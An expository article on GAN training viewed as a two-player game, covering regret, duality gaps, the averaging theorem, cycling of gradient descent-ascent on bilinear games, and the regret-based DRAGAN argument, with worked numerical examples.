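# Online learning and game-theoretic methods for stabilising GAN training

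## The two-player game behind a GAN, and what regret means

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing new data, most often images, that resemble a given collection. One neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples, and another, the discriminator, scores samples as real or generated. Each network learns from the other's output, so training is a two-player game rather than a search for the minimum of one fixed loss.

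The equilibrium of a game is harder to find than the minimum of a loss function, and GAN training often cycles, diverges or collapses onto a few kinds of output. Starting in 2017, researchers tried to fix these problems with update rules from game theory and from online learning, the study of repeated decisions whose losses are revealed only after each decision. Their proposals range from training against past opponents to taking gradient steps based on a prediction of the opponent's next move. All of them start by treating the GAN as a game with an explicit payoff.

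### The original payoff

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Let θ stand for the generator's parameters and φ for the discriminator's. The generator takes a vector z of random noise and maps it to a sample G(z; θ). The discriminator takes a sample x and returns a number D(x; φ) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. The payoff is

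L(θ, φ) = E_x[log D(x; φ)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z; θ); φ))],

where E_x is an average over real data and E_z an average over noise. The first term rises as real samples get scores near 1, the second as generated samples get scores near 0. Training the discriminator raises L and training the generator lowers it, so the problem is to find

min_θ max_φ L(θ, φ).

One player's loss is exactly the other's gain, which makes this a zero-sum game.

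For a fixed generator, the best discriminator returns p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the density of the real data and q the density of the generated samples. With that discriminator, the payoff equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The ideal generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator can then do no better than output ½ for every sample. This argument applies when each player can choose any function. In practice, the players are neural networks trained by adjusting their parameters, L is not convex in θ, and Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that their convergence proof does not carry over.

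What people run in practice is gradient descent-ascent. With step size η, the simultaneous version is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇_θ L(θₜ, φₜ)
φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + η ∇_φ L(θₜ, φₜ).

In the alternating version, one player moves first and the other responds to the new position, so the second line, for instance, uses θₜ₊₁ in place of θₜ. The 2014 paper alternated, with one or more discriminator steps before each generator step. Goodfellow later preferred simultaneous steps, one for each player. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the two versions can behave very differently even when each player controls a single number. In both versions, small random batches of data and noise are used to estimate the averages, so every gradient is noisy.

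The payoff above also trains the generator badly at the start. Early samples look nothing like the data, so the discriminator rejects them with near certainty and log(1 − D) becomes nearly flat. A discriminator normally computes D by passing a raw score through the sigmoid function. If it gives a generated image a probability of 0.01 of being real, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the raw score is only 0.01 in size. Goodfellow and colleagues advised training the generator to maximise log D on its samples instead, and the slope of log D at the same point is 0.99.

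This non-saturating loss became the usual choice. With it, the two players' losses no longer cancel, so the game is not zero-sum and no single payoff describes it, as Goodfellow (2017) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*. A guarantee for zero-sum games therefore applies to a slightly different game from the one many practitioners play.

### The Wasserstein version

Another proposal was to change the payoff itself. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) argued that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a poor thing to minimise when real and generated data barely overlap. Their example has real data on a vertical line through the origin and generated data on a parallel line at horizontal distance θ. The divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, so it has no slope to guide the generator towards θ = 0. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that mass must move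 to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it equals |θ|, which slopes towards zero everywhere except at θ = 0.

The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) has the payoff

L(θ, φ) = E_x[D(x; φ)] − E_z[D(G(z; θ); φ)].

Here D may return any real number, and researchers call it a critic instead of a discriminator because it no longer classifies. The critic must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning its scores for two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. Without this limit, multiplying all its scores by a thousand would multiply the payoff by a thousand, so no maximum would exist. The maximum of L over all 1-Lipschitz critics is the Wasserstein distance.

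It is difficult to hold a neural network to that limit. Arjovsky and colleagues used weight clipping, which resets any weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearer end of the range after each critic update. This bounds the critic's Lipschitz constant, though not necessarily at 1, and a different bound only rescales the distance. They called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit but kept it because it was simple and worked well enough. A wide range slows the critic's training, and a narrow one can make gradients vanish in deep networks.

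Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping drives most weights to the two ends of the range and leaves the critic with very simple functions. They replaced it with a gradient penalty. A differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient with respect to its input has norm at most 1 everywhere, so they subtracted from the critic's payoff the term

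λ E_x̂[(‖∇_x̂ D(x̂; φ)‖ − 1)²], with λ = 10.

Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one. The penalty applies whether the gradient norm is above or below 1, because the optimal critic has gradient norm 1 almost everywhere on the data. This variant, WGAN-GP, appears in many of the experiments that tested game-theoretic methods. Plain WGAN is a zero-sum game, but WGAN-GP is not quite one, because the penalty depends on the generated samples but enters only the critic's update.

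### How training fails

Oscillation is the training failure most closely related to the mathematics of the two-player game. Goodfellow describes GANs that switch from generating one kind of sample to generating another and never settle. Each player improves on its own objective at every step, but each step can undo the other player's progress.

In other runs the parameters or the image quality get worse. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, trained DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, on photographs of faces and of bedrooms, repeating each setting several times. When both networks shared one learning rate, every run on these two datasets eventually diverged.

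Mode collapse means that the generator produces a few kinds of output and misses the rest of the data. (A mode is a peak of the data distribution, such as one digit in a set of handwritten digits.) According to Goodfellow, total collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce many images with the same colours and textures, or several views of the same dog. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) explains the mechanism. The discriminator judges each sample separately, so nothing in its gradient pushes the samples apart. They all move towards whatever point currently gets the best score. The discriminator then learns to reject that point and the samples move together to another, so collapse and oscillation are often the same event.

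Mode collapse also has a game-theoretic interpretation. In min_θ max_φ L, the generator must do well against the best discriminator. In the reverse order, max_φ min_θ L, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, and its best response is to send every z to the single highest-scoring point. Gradient descent-ascent favours neither order. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that training the critic to its optimum rules out collapse, but their default of five critic steps per generator step does not reach the optimum. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained six network designs on bedroom images, only WGAN-GP trained successfully on all six with the same settings. Every other method, including weight-clipped WGAN, was unstable or collapsed on some of them.

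### Scoring the images

A GAN produces samples but no explicit probability for an image, so researchers cannot easily score it by the likelihood of held-out data. Instead, they rely on a second network called Inception, an image classifier pretrained on the thousand classes of ImageNet.

Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception score. For a generated image x, the classifier returns probabilities p(y|x) over classes y. A recognisable image gives a distribution concentrated on one class. A varied set of images gives an average distribution p(y) that spreads over many classes. The score combines the two wishes:

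IS = exp(E_x[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. If the classifier is certain about every image and the images fall evenly into ten classes, the score is 10. If they all fall into one class, it is 1. Higher is better, and the measurement needs a large sample, about 50,000 images.

This formula does not use real data, so a generator that had memorised one perfect picture per class would score very well. The range of scores also depends on what the images show. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) notes that scores are low on photographs of house numbers because ImageNet's classes include hardly any digits.

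Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to bring the real data back in. They feed both real and generated images through Inception, take the activations of its last pooling layer, and summarise each set by its mean and covariance, as if it were Gaussian. With mean m and covariance C for generated images, and m′ and C′ for real ones,

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½),

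where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and identical statistics give zero. In their tests FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles or foreign images to a set of faces, and it tracked the damage more consistently than the Inception score did.

Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly assembled network designs on small ImageNet pictures and counted an Inception score above 5.0 as success. Of these, 147 succeeded only with the gradient penalty, 42 succeeded with both the penalty and the standard GAN objective, 11 failed with both, and none succeeded only with the standard objective. Any new update rule had to compete with the gradient penalty's results. The Inception score and FID evaluate only the generator's pictures, so a good FID is no evidence that the two players have reached a resting point.

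### Equilibrium and the duality gap

The resting point of a game is an equilibrium. A pure equilibrium is a pair (θ, φ) from which neither player gains by changing alone:

L(θ, φ′) ≤ L(θ, φ) ≤ L(θ′, φ) for all θ′ and φ′.

A GAN is not guaranteed to have a pure equilibrium. A mixed equilibrium is a weaker requirement, in which each player chooses a probability distribution over parameter settings. The payoff is the average of L over both distributions, and neither player gains by changing its distribution alone. A generator with a single setting θ is still a pure choice, even though the noise z varies its images. A mixed generator is a collection of networks, one of which is picked at random for each sample.

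Rock-paper-scissors shows how a player can benefit from mixing its choices at random. *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2017) uses the game with a payoff of 1 when the maximising player wins, −1 when it loses and 0 for a draw. If the minimising player commits to rock, the opponent answers with paper and the payoff is 1. Paper and scissors can be beaten in the same way, so every pure choice has a worst-case payoff of 1. If the minimising player instead draws each of the three with probability ⅓, any answer wins, loses and draws a third of the time each, so the worst-case expected payoff is 0. The best mixed choice can never have a higher worst case than the best pure one, because a pure choice is a mixture with all the probability on one option.

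Exact equilibria are usually too much to ask of an algorithm. In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing alone. The duality gap puts both possible gains into one number:

DG(θ, φ) = max_φ′ L(θ, φ′) − min_θ′ L(θ′, φ).

Adding and subtracting L(θ, φ) splits the gap into the amounts the discriminator and the generator could each gain by switching strategy while the other stays fixed. Neither amount can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the gap is 2 if both players commit to rock, because each could gain 1 by switching to paper, and 0 if both mix evenly.

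For the original GAN payoff, the gap also limits how far the distribution of generated images can be from the data. With unrestricted players, the first term is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the second term is at most −log 4, because one possible θ′ reproduces the data. So the gap is at least twice the divergence. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that the exact gap is NP-hard to find, because both the maximisation and the minimisation involve non-convex functions. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) estimates the gap by copying the current networks and training each copy for a fixed number of steps against its frozen opponent. Either copy can stop short of the true best response, so, sampling noise aside, the estimate tends to be too low.

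### Regret

Online learning looks at the game from one player's chair. In each of T rounds the player picks θₜ, only then learns the loss function fₜ for that round, and pays fₜ(θₜ). The losses may come from any source, including an adversary. For a GAN generator, fₜ(θ) = L(θ, φₜ): the current discriminator sets the loss. Regret compares the player's total with that of the best single choice in hindsight:

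Regret = Σₜ fₜ(θₜ) − min_θ Σₜ fₜ(θ), with both sums over t = 1, …, T.

For the discriminator the signs flip: its regret is the best total payoff available from one fixed φ, minus the total it collected.

Regret compares a player's loss with that of a fixed choice because matching the best choice for every round can be impossible. *Game-theoretic View on GAN Dynamics* (Daskalakis, Feng and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a coin-flip example. In each round, the player picks a number x between 0 and 1, and the loss is x or 1 − x with equal chance. Any algorithm loses ½ per round on average, while a player who knew each flip in advance would lose nothing. Algorithms can succeed against a fixed choice, and a no-regret algorithm is one whose regret divided by the number of rounds T goes to zero as T grows.

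The obvious strategy is to play whatever would have done best so far, known as follow-the-leader. It can fail badly. Take the payoff L = θφ with θ between −1 and 1, and let the opponent play φ = 0.5, −1 and 1. Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) adds a penalty R that discourages sudden changes:

θₜ = the θ that minimises f₁(θ) + … + fₜ₋₁(θ) + R(θ)/η.

The table runs both strategies from a start at 0, with R(θ) = θ²/2 and η = 0.5 for FTRL.

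| Round | φₜ | Follow-the-leader: θₜ | Loss | FTRL: θₜ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.5 | | 2 | | 0.5 |

The three values of φ sum to 0.5, so the best fixed choice is θ = −1, with a total loss of −0.5. Follow-the-leader has regret 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5, and FTRL has regret 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If the opponent keeps alternating between −1 and 1, follow-the-leader switches between θ = −1 and θ = 1 and has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, so its regret grows in proportion to T. FTRL with η = 2/√T moves only between −1/√T and 1/√T. Its total loss is about √T, so its regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

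More generally, when every loss is convex and has bounded slope, and the set of choices is convex and bounded, FTRL with a suitable η keeps average regret at or below a constant times 1/√T, whatever the opponent does. A deep generator's loss is not convex in θ, so this guarantee does not cover it.

With the squared penalty and linear losses, FTRL turns into something familiar. Let gₜ be the gradient of fₜ. Setting the derivative of the FTRL objective to zero gives θₜ = −η(g₁ + … + gₜ₋₁), which is the same as

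θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ.

This is online gradient descent, and with η = 0.5 it produces the FTRL column of the table. For convex losses that are not linear, replacing each loss with its tangent at θₜ gives the same rule. In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, each player therefore runs online gradient descent against the other. In a convex-concave game, one whose payoff is convex in θ and concave in φ, low regret for both players brings their average choices close to an equilibrium.

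## From low regret to equilibrium, and why gradient training circles (1996 to 2025)

Freund and Schapire proved the link between low regret and equilibrium before GANs existed, in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996). Their proof covers games with a finite table of losses, in which one player picks a row and the other a column. The journal version is *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Their learner keeps a weight on every row, starting from 1, and plays each row with probability proportional to its weight. After each round it multiplies every row's weight by β raised to the power of the loss that row would have incurred, where β is a number a little below 1. This makes the learner less likely to play rows that would have done badly.

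With n rows, losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable β, the learner's average loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed mixture by at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T. For rock-paper-scissors, this margin is about 0.048 after 1,000 rounds. Freund and Schapire then matched the learner with an opponent who answers every mixture with the most damaging column. The worst-case loss of the learner's average mixture is then within the same margin of the lowest worst-case loss that any mixture can achieve. The argument also gave a short new proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem, which states that min max equals max min in such games when both players may mix.

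### The averaging theorem

An opponent who always plays a best response has regret of at most zero. The same reasoning covers two learning players who both have some regret, and it extends from payoff tables to any convex-concave payoff. This version is so widely known that *Parameter-free Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) labels it simply "Folk Theorem".

Suppose the generator plays θ₁, …, θ_T and the discriminator plays φ₁, …, φ_T. With all sums over t = 1, …, T, their regrets are

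R1 = Σ L(θₜ, φₜ) − min_θ Σ L(θ, φₜ)
R2 = max_φ Σ L(θₜ, φ) − Σ L(θₜ, φₜ).

Now add them, and the payoff from actual play cancels:

R1 + R2 = max_φ Σ L(θₜ, φ) − min_θ Σ L(θ, φₜ).

Let θ̄ and φ̄ be the averages of the settings played. Since L is convex in θ, the payoff at the average setting is no higher than the average of the payoffs, which is Jensen's inequality. Since L is concave in φ, the reverse holds for the discriminator:

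L(θ̄, φ) ≤ (1/T) Σ L(θₜ, φ) for every φ
L(θ, φ̄) ≥ (1/T) Σ L(θ, φₜ) for every θ.

Take the maximum of the first line over φ and the minimum of the second over θ, then subtract. The left side is the duality gap of the averages and the right side is the sum of the regrets divided by T:

DG(θ̄, φ̄) ≤ (R1 + R2)/T.

So neither player can gain more than ε = (R1 + R2)/T by changing strategy alone, which means the average strategies form an ε-equilibrium. If both players use no-regret algorithms, ε goes to zero as T grows.

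We can check the theorem on the three-round FTRL run on L = θφ from the previous section. The generator's regret was 1. Its choices 0, −0.25 and 0.25 sum to zero, so any fixed φ would have given the discriminator a total payoff of 0. The discriminator's actual total was 0.5, so its regret is −0.5. Regret can be negative because the player may change its choice between rounds, while regret compares it with a single fixed choice. The theorem bounds the gap by (1 − 0.5)/3 = 1/6. The averages are θ̄ = 0 and φ̄ = 1/6, and with both players confined to the range from −1 to 1, the gap is |θ̄| + |φ̄| = 1/6. The bound is exact here because the payoff is linear in each player's choice, which makes Jensen's inequality an equality.

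### How fast gradient steps get there

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced online gradient descent for convex losses and applied it to repeated games. Its regret bound takes only a few lines. Let D be the largest distance between two points of the parameter set and G the largest norm of any gradient. If a step leaves the set, the player moves to the nearest point inside, which never increases the distance to any point of the set. So for every fixed θ,

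‖θₜ₊₁ − θ‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ‖² − 2η gₜ·(θₜ − θ) + η²G².

By convexity, the loss at θₜ exceeds the loss at θ by at most gₜ·(θₜ − θ). Substitute this, sum over all rounds, and the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last. What remains is

R1 ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

Reducing the step size increases the first term and decreases the second. Choosing η = D/(G√T) balances them and gives R1 ≤ DG√T. The same bound holds for the discriminator if D and G apply to both players, so the gap of the averages is at most 2DG/√T. On L = θφ, with both players between −1 and 1, D is 2 and G is 1, so the bound is 4/√T. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes 160,000 rounds, and each further digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many.

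Gidel and colleagues also proved a bound for noisy gradients, such as those GANs compute from random batches. The expected gap of the averages is at most D²/(2ηT) + η(M² + σ²)/2, where D is now the diameter of the joint parameter set, M² bounds the mean squared norm of the noisy gradient and σ² bounds its variance. With a fixed step size η, the second term does not shrink as T grows, so getting the 1/√T rate requires a smaller η for a longer planned run.

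The argument requires a convex-concave payoff, which the proof uses for both the regret bound and Jensen's inequality. It also requires bounded parameter sets, because otherwise D is infinite and G may be too. The guarantee covers only the average iterate, and the proof does not constrain the final parameters, θ_T and φ_T. Later work removes the need for bounded parameter sets, but only with specially designed algorithms. The one in *Dealing with unbounded gradients in stochastic saddle-point optimization* (2024) adds penalty terms that cancel the contribution of very large parameters.

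### The game L = θφ

The game L = θφ, where θ and φ can be any real numbers, is the smallest one that shows how the last iterate can behave. It is also a very small Wasserstein GAN. Gidel and colleagues use a generator that multiplies its noise by θ and a critic that multiplies its input by φ. If the noise has mean 1 and the data have mean m, the payoff is φ(m − θ). Measuring θ from m and flipping the sign of φ turns this into θφ, whose only equilibrium is (0, 0).

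The slope of L in θ is φ, and the slope in φ is θ. Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent is therefore

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηφₜ
φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + ηθₜ.

Square both lines and add them. The terms −2ηθₜφₜ and +2ηθₜφₜ cancel, which leaves

θₜ₊₁² + φₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(θₜ² + φₜ²).

Every step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the factor is 1.01 per step, about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. Cutting η to 0.01 only slows the growth, so that a factor of 2.7 takes 10,000 steps. This growth occurs even though both players have exact, noise-free gradients.

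Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain this geometrically. With infinitely small steps, the pair (θ, φ) moves along a circle around the equilibrium. A step of finite length follows the tangent to that circle, so it always ends outside the circle.

With alternating steps, generator first, the second update becomes φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + ηθₜ₊₁. This small change removes the growth. Bailey and colleagues found a quantity that alternating steps leave unchanged, which for this game is

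θₜ² + φₜ² − ηθₜφₜ.

For η below 2, the points with the same value of this quantity form an ellipse around the origin. The players stay on the ellipse where they started, so they neither diverge nor converge to the equilibrium. With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the squared distance from equilibrium stays between about 0.95 and 1.05.

A very large step size, η = 1, makes both behaviours visible within a few steps.

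| Step | Simultaneous (θ, φ) | Squared distance | Alternating (θ, φ) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 4 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | 8 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | 16 | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| 5 | (−4, −4) | 32 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| 6 | (0, −8) | 64 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The alternating players return to their starting point after six steps. Their first six positions average exactly (0, 0), the equilibrium, although the players never reach it. The simultaneous players' first six positions average about (−1.33, 0.17), which is farther from the equilibrium than their starting point.

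Gidel and colleagues proved that this contrast holds for the whole game. The simultaneous update gives ηφₜ = θₜ − θₜ₊₁. Summing over T steps, everything between the first and the last position cancels, so

φ̄ = (θ₀ − θ_T)/(ηT),

and θ̄ has a similar formula. Alternating steps obey nearly the same formulas. There θ_T stays bounded, so the averages approach zero at the rate 1/(ηT). With simultaneous steps θ_T grows exponentially, which eventually overwhelms the T in the denominator. Take η = 0.1 and a start at distance 1. The average of the simultaneous positions is about 0.26 from equilibrium after 100 steps, which looks like progress, but it is 1.4 away after 1,000 steps and about 105 away after 2,000. Gidel and colleagues extended the result to every unconstrained bilinear game that has an equilibrium. Such a game splits into independent copies of θφ, each with its own effective step size.

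The average diverges, even though both players run online gradient descent on a payoff that is linear in each player's choice, because the game lacks the boundedness that the theorem requires. When φ can be any number, the discriminator's possible gain against any θ̄ other than zero is infinite. The generator's gradient is φ itself, so no gradient bound G exists either. The divergence also depends on keeping the step size fixed as the run gets longer. If the players instead set η = 1/√T for a run of T steps, following the regret bound, the squared distance from equilibrium grows over the entire run by a factor of (1 + 1/T)^T, which is always less than e, about 2.72. The last iterate still ends farther from equilibrium than it started, but for a start at distance 1, the formulas for θ̄ and φ̄ put the average within 2.65/√T of equilibrium. This is the theorem's rate, and the run of 100 steps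 with η = 0.1 is an example.

Bailey and colleagues proved that a player who takes turns with its opponent has bounded total regret at any fixed step size, whatever the opponent does. Their measure of regret counts each of the opponent's choices twice, once against the player's setting before its move and once against the setting after it. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) proved that the averages of alternating steps reach a gap of order 1/T when players are confined to bounded sets and the game has an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. Earlier proofs of that rate all needed some form of optimistic step, which uses the last gradient as a forecast of the next. Nan and colleagues also computed worst cases numerically for runs of 5 to 50 steps, and alternating steps again appeared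 to achieve 1/T, while simultaneous steps appeared to achieve only 1/√T.

### Cycling under other learning rules

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) showed that circling is not limited to plain gradient steps and cannot be cured by choosing a better regulariser. The setting is two-player zero-sum games in which each player chooses probabilities over finitely many actions. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. If θ and φ are each player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, the expected payoff is again θφ.

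Their theorem concerns FTRL in continuous time, with infinitely small steps and exact payoffs. It requires the game to have an interior equilibrium, in which both players give every action positive probability. From almost every starting point, the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The result holds for any strictly convex regulariser that satisfies a mild smoothness condition, and the two players may use different regularisers.

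The proof first shows that the motion preserves volume. FTRL turns the accumulated payoffs of a player's actions into probabilities, and each action's payoff depends on the opponent's strategy but not on the player's own. A cloud of starting points, plotted by the differences between these accumulated payoffs, can therefore change shape but not shrink to a point. The proof then uses a conserved quantity to show that the motion stays bounded. For unconstrained L = θφ, this quantity is θ² + φ², because θ changes at the rate −φ and φ at the rate θ, so the changes in the two squares cancel. By a theorem Poincaré proved in 1890, bounded, volume-preserving motion keeps returning close to where it started, for almost every starting point.

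Meanwhile, each player's average regret falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is elapsed time. This is faster than the 1/√t that FTRL can guarantee in discrete rounds. Regret therefore cannot show whether the players settle or circle forever. The theorem covers the continuous version of multiplicative weights, the rule Freund and Schapire used to compute equilibria, so this rule also cycles when both players use it.

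Games without an interior equilibrium behave a little differently. One example is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that loses to everything. Under a slightly stronger condition on the regularisers, the probability of that action goes to zero and the players circle among the other three. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that play can settle on a single point only if the game's one equilibrium is pure.

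Steps of finite size make the situation worse. Bailey and colleagues report an earlier theorem by Bailey and Piliouras that simultaneous FTRL moves away from an interior equilibrium at every step size, even if the steps shrink over time. In *Optimistic Mirror Descent in Saddle-Point Problems*, Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018) found a similar failure in mirror descent, a family of methods that includes gradient descent. Even with exact gradients, it does not converge to an interior equilibrium of a bilinear game unless it starts there.

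None of these theorems proves that a deep GAN must cycle, because its players choose real-valued network weights and its payoff is not linear in them. But if a method circles in matching pennies, there is no general reason to expect it to converge in a harder game.

### Why averaging does not simply rescue a GAN

The obvious response is to let the players circle and keep the average of their strategies. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues, 2017) made this point about the small convex-concave games that GAN researchers had used to illustrate cycling. Averaging also works on a large scale. Nan and colleagues note that no-regret learning was the method behind superhuman poker programs. But in a table game like matching pennies, a strategy is a list of probabilities, so the average of "always heads" and "always tails" is a fair coin, which mixes the two.

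The average of two networks' weights is a third network, and it need not behave like either of the originals or like a mixture of them. To see how badly this can go, give the generator in the small Wasserstein GAN two layers, with weights a and b, so that it multiplies its noise by ab. Let the noise and the data both have mean 1. The payoff is

L = φ(1 − ab), with φ between −1 and 1.

The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) define the same generator, and the critic can gain nothing against either. Suppose the generator alternates between these two settings while the critic stays at φ = 0. Both players then have zero regret. The average of the generator's weights is (0, 0), which gives a generator that outputs zero for every input, and a critic with φ = 1 gains 1 against it. The duality gap is therefore 1, whereas the averages would be an exact equilibrium if the theorem applied.

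The argument fails at the step that uses Jensen's inequality. At φ = 1 the payoff is zero at both of the settings played but 1 at their average, where convexity would require at most zero. Full-sized networks have many more symmetries of this kind. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the network's output, and averaging the two lists can produce a different function.

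Averaging does work when it is applied to the generator's distribution and the discriminator's scores. The GAN payoff is an average over generated samples, so it is linear in their distribution. It is also concave in the discriminator's scores, in both the original and Wasserstein versions. The theorem's averages are then a mixture of all the past generators and a discriminator that outputs the mean of the past discriminators' scores. In the example, picking (1, 1) or (−1, −1) at random leaves the critic with nothing to gain.

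Averaged weights may still be useful in practice. Gidel and colleagues measured better image scores with them in some experiments, plausibly because weights from the same stretch of training are close together, and a network's output changes almost linearly over such small differences. The theorem does not cover that case. Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues concluded that outside convex-concave problems "averaging offers no tangible benefits", and analysed the last iterate instead. Their conclusion is fair as a judgement of the theory but too strong as a prediction about image quality.

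A true mixture also requires storing the generator from every step, so a run of 100,000 steps would leave 100,000 generators to store. Mixing repairs only the second half of the proof, the step from low regret to a small gap. The players must still achieve low regret, and Kodali and colleagues note that minimising regret is computationally hard when the losses are not convex.

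## GAN training described as regret minimisation (2017)

In May 2017, Kodali and colleagues used the averaging theorem to explain GAN training and proposed a new penalty for the discriminator. They called the method DRAGAN (Deep Regret Analytic Generative Adversarial Networks). They argued against the usual view that the discriminator measures a divergence between real and generated data and that the generator steadily reduces it.

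### The case against steady divergence minimisation

The usual view of GAN training goes back to the convergence proof of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update. The generator then minimises a convex function of its own distribution, so with small enough steps that distribution converges to the data distribution. But their experiments used only one discriminator step per generator step. They explained that fully optimising the discriminator in every round would take too much computation and would overfit on a finite dataset. They expected the discriminator to stay near its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly.

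Kodali and colleagues' first premise is that real training does not meet this condition, so a generator step need not reduce any divergence. The game L = θφ from the previous section shows this. If the critic is limited to φ between −1 and 1, the value of L is at most |θ|, so |θ| is the distance a fully trained critic would measure. When the players alternate with η = 1, this distance starts at 1, falls to 0 after two steps and returns to 1 after three.

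The second premise is that gradient training amounts to two players running online gradient descent against each other, exactly if they update simultaneously and approximately if they alternate. The third premise is the averaging theorem for convex-concave games with bounded parameter sets. Neither player ever has to find a best response, so the proof can use low regret in place of an optimal discriminator.

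This version of the proof also allows for random batches. Online-to-batch conversion, a standard result, turns regret on sampled data into a bound on how well the average generator performs on the full data distribution. But the bound requires a fresh real sample in every round, and GAN training normally reuses the same images many times.

From this, Kodali and colleagues concluded that in the convex-concave case "alternating gradient updates will be stable", and that competition between the networks is not the only cause of unstable training. The first claim is too strong, because L = θφ is convex-concave and alternating gradient updates circle its equilibrium forever. Only the players' averaged parameters converge, and people who train GANs usually keep the last generator.

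### Local regret

The argument still has to get from convex-concave games to neural networks. Low regret against a non-convex loss is computationally out of reach in general, because if the loss never changed, a no-regret player would have to find its global minimum, which is an NP-hard problem. Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, proposed a weaker target that gradient methods can reach. They average the last w losses,

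Fₜ(θ) = (1/w)(fₜ(θ) + fₜ₋₁(θ) + … + fₜ₋w₊₁(θ)),

and define local regret as

Σₜ ‖∇Fₜ(θₜ)‖², with the sum over t = 1, …, T.

A player with low local regret is usually at a point where the average of its recent losses is nearly flat. This is the online version of finding a point with a small gradient, the goal of ordinary non-convex optimisation.

Their algorithm takes gradient steps on Fₜ until the gradient's norm is at most δ/w, then plays the resulting point. In the next round, one new loss enters the window and one old loss leaves. If no loss has a gradient larger than G, this changes the averaged gradient by at most 2G/w. The averaged gradient's squared norm is therefore at most (δ + 2G)²/w² in each round, and local regret is at most (δ + 2G)²T/w².

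When both players of a game use this algorithm, both averaged gradients are small in at least one round. Hazan and colleagues call this a smoothed local equilibrium. By their theorem, if δ = G, the window is 100 rounds and the game lasts 200 rounds, both averaged gradients are at most 0.06G in that round.

Apart from its alternating updates, ordinary GAN training corresponds to a window of w = 1, the case Kodali and colleagues relied on. The bound on local regret then grows in proportion to T. For the same δ, the theorem guarantees only that some round has gradients below about 4.2G, which adds nothing because gradients are already assumed not to exceed G. A sharper proof would not help much, because Hazan and colleagues also showed that random losses can make every algorithm's local regret grow in proportion to T when w = 1.

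Larger windows give a real guarantee, but the players can keep moving even when their averaged gradients are small. The alternating players on L = θφ with η = 1 repeat the same six positions, which average to (0, 0). The generator's averaged gradient is the mean of the recent values of φ, and the discriminator's is the mean of the recent values of θ. With a window of 6, both are zero from the sixth round on, so the players count as being at a smoothed local equilibrium even though they keep circling.

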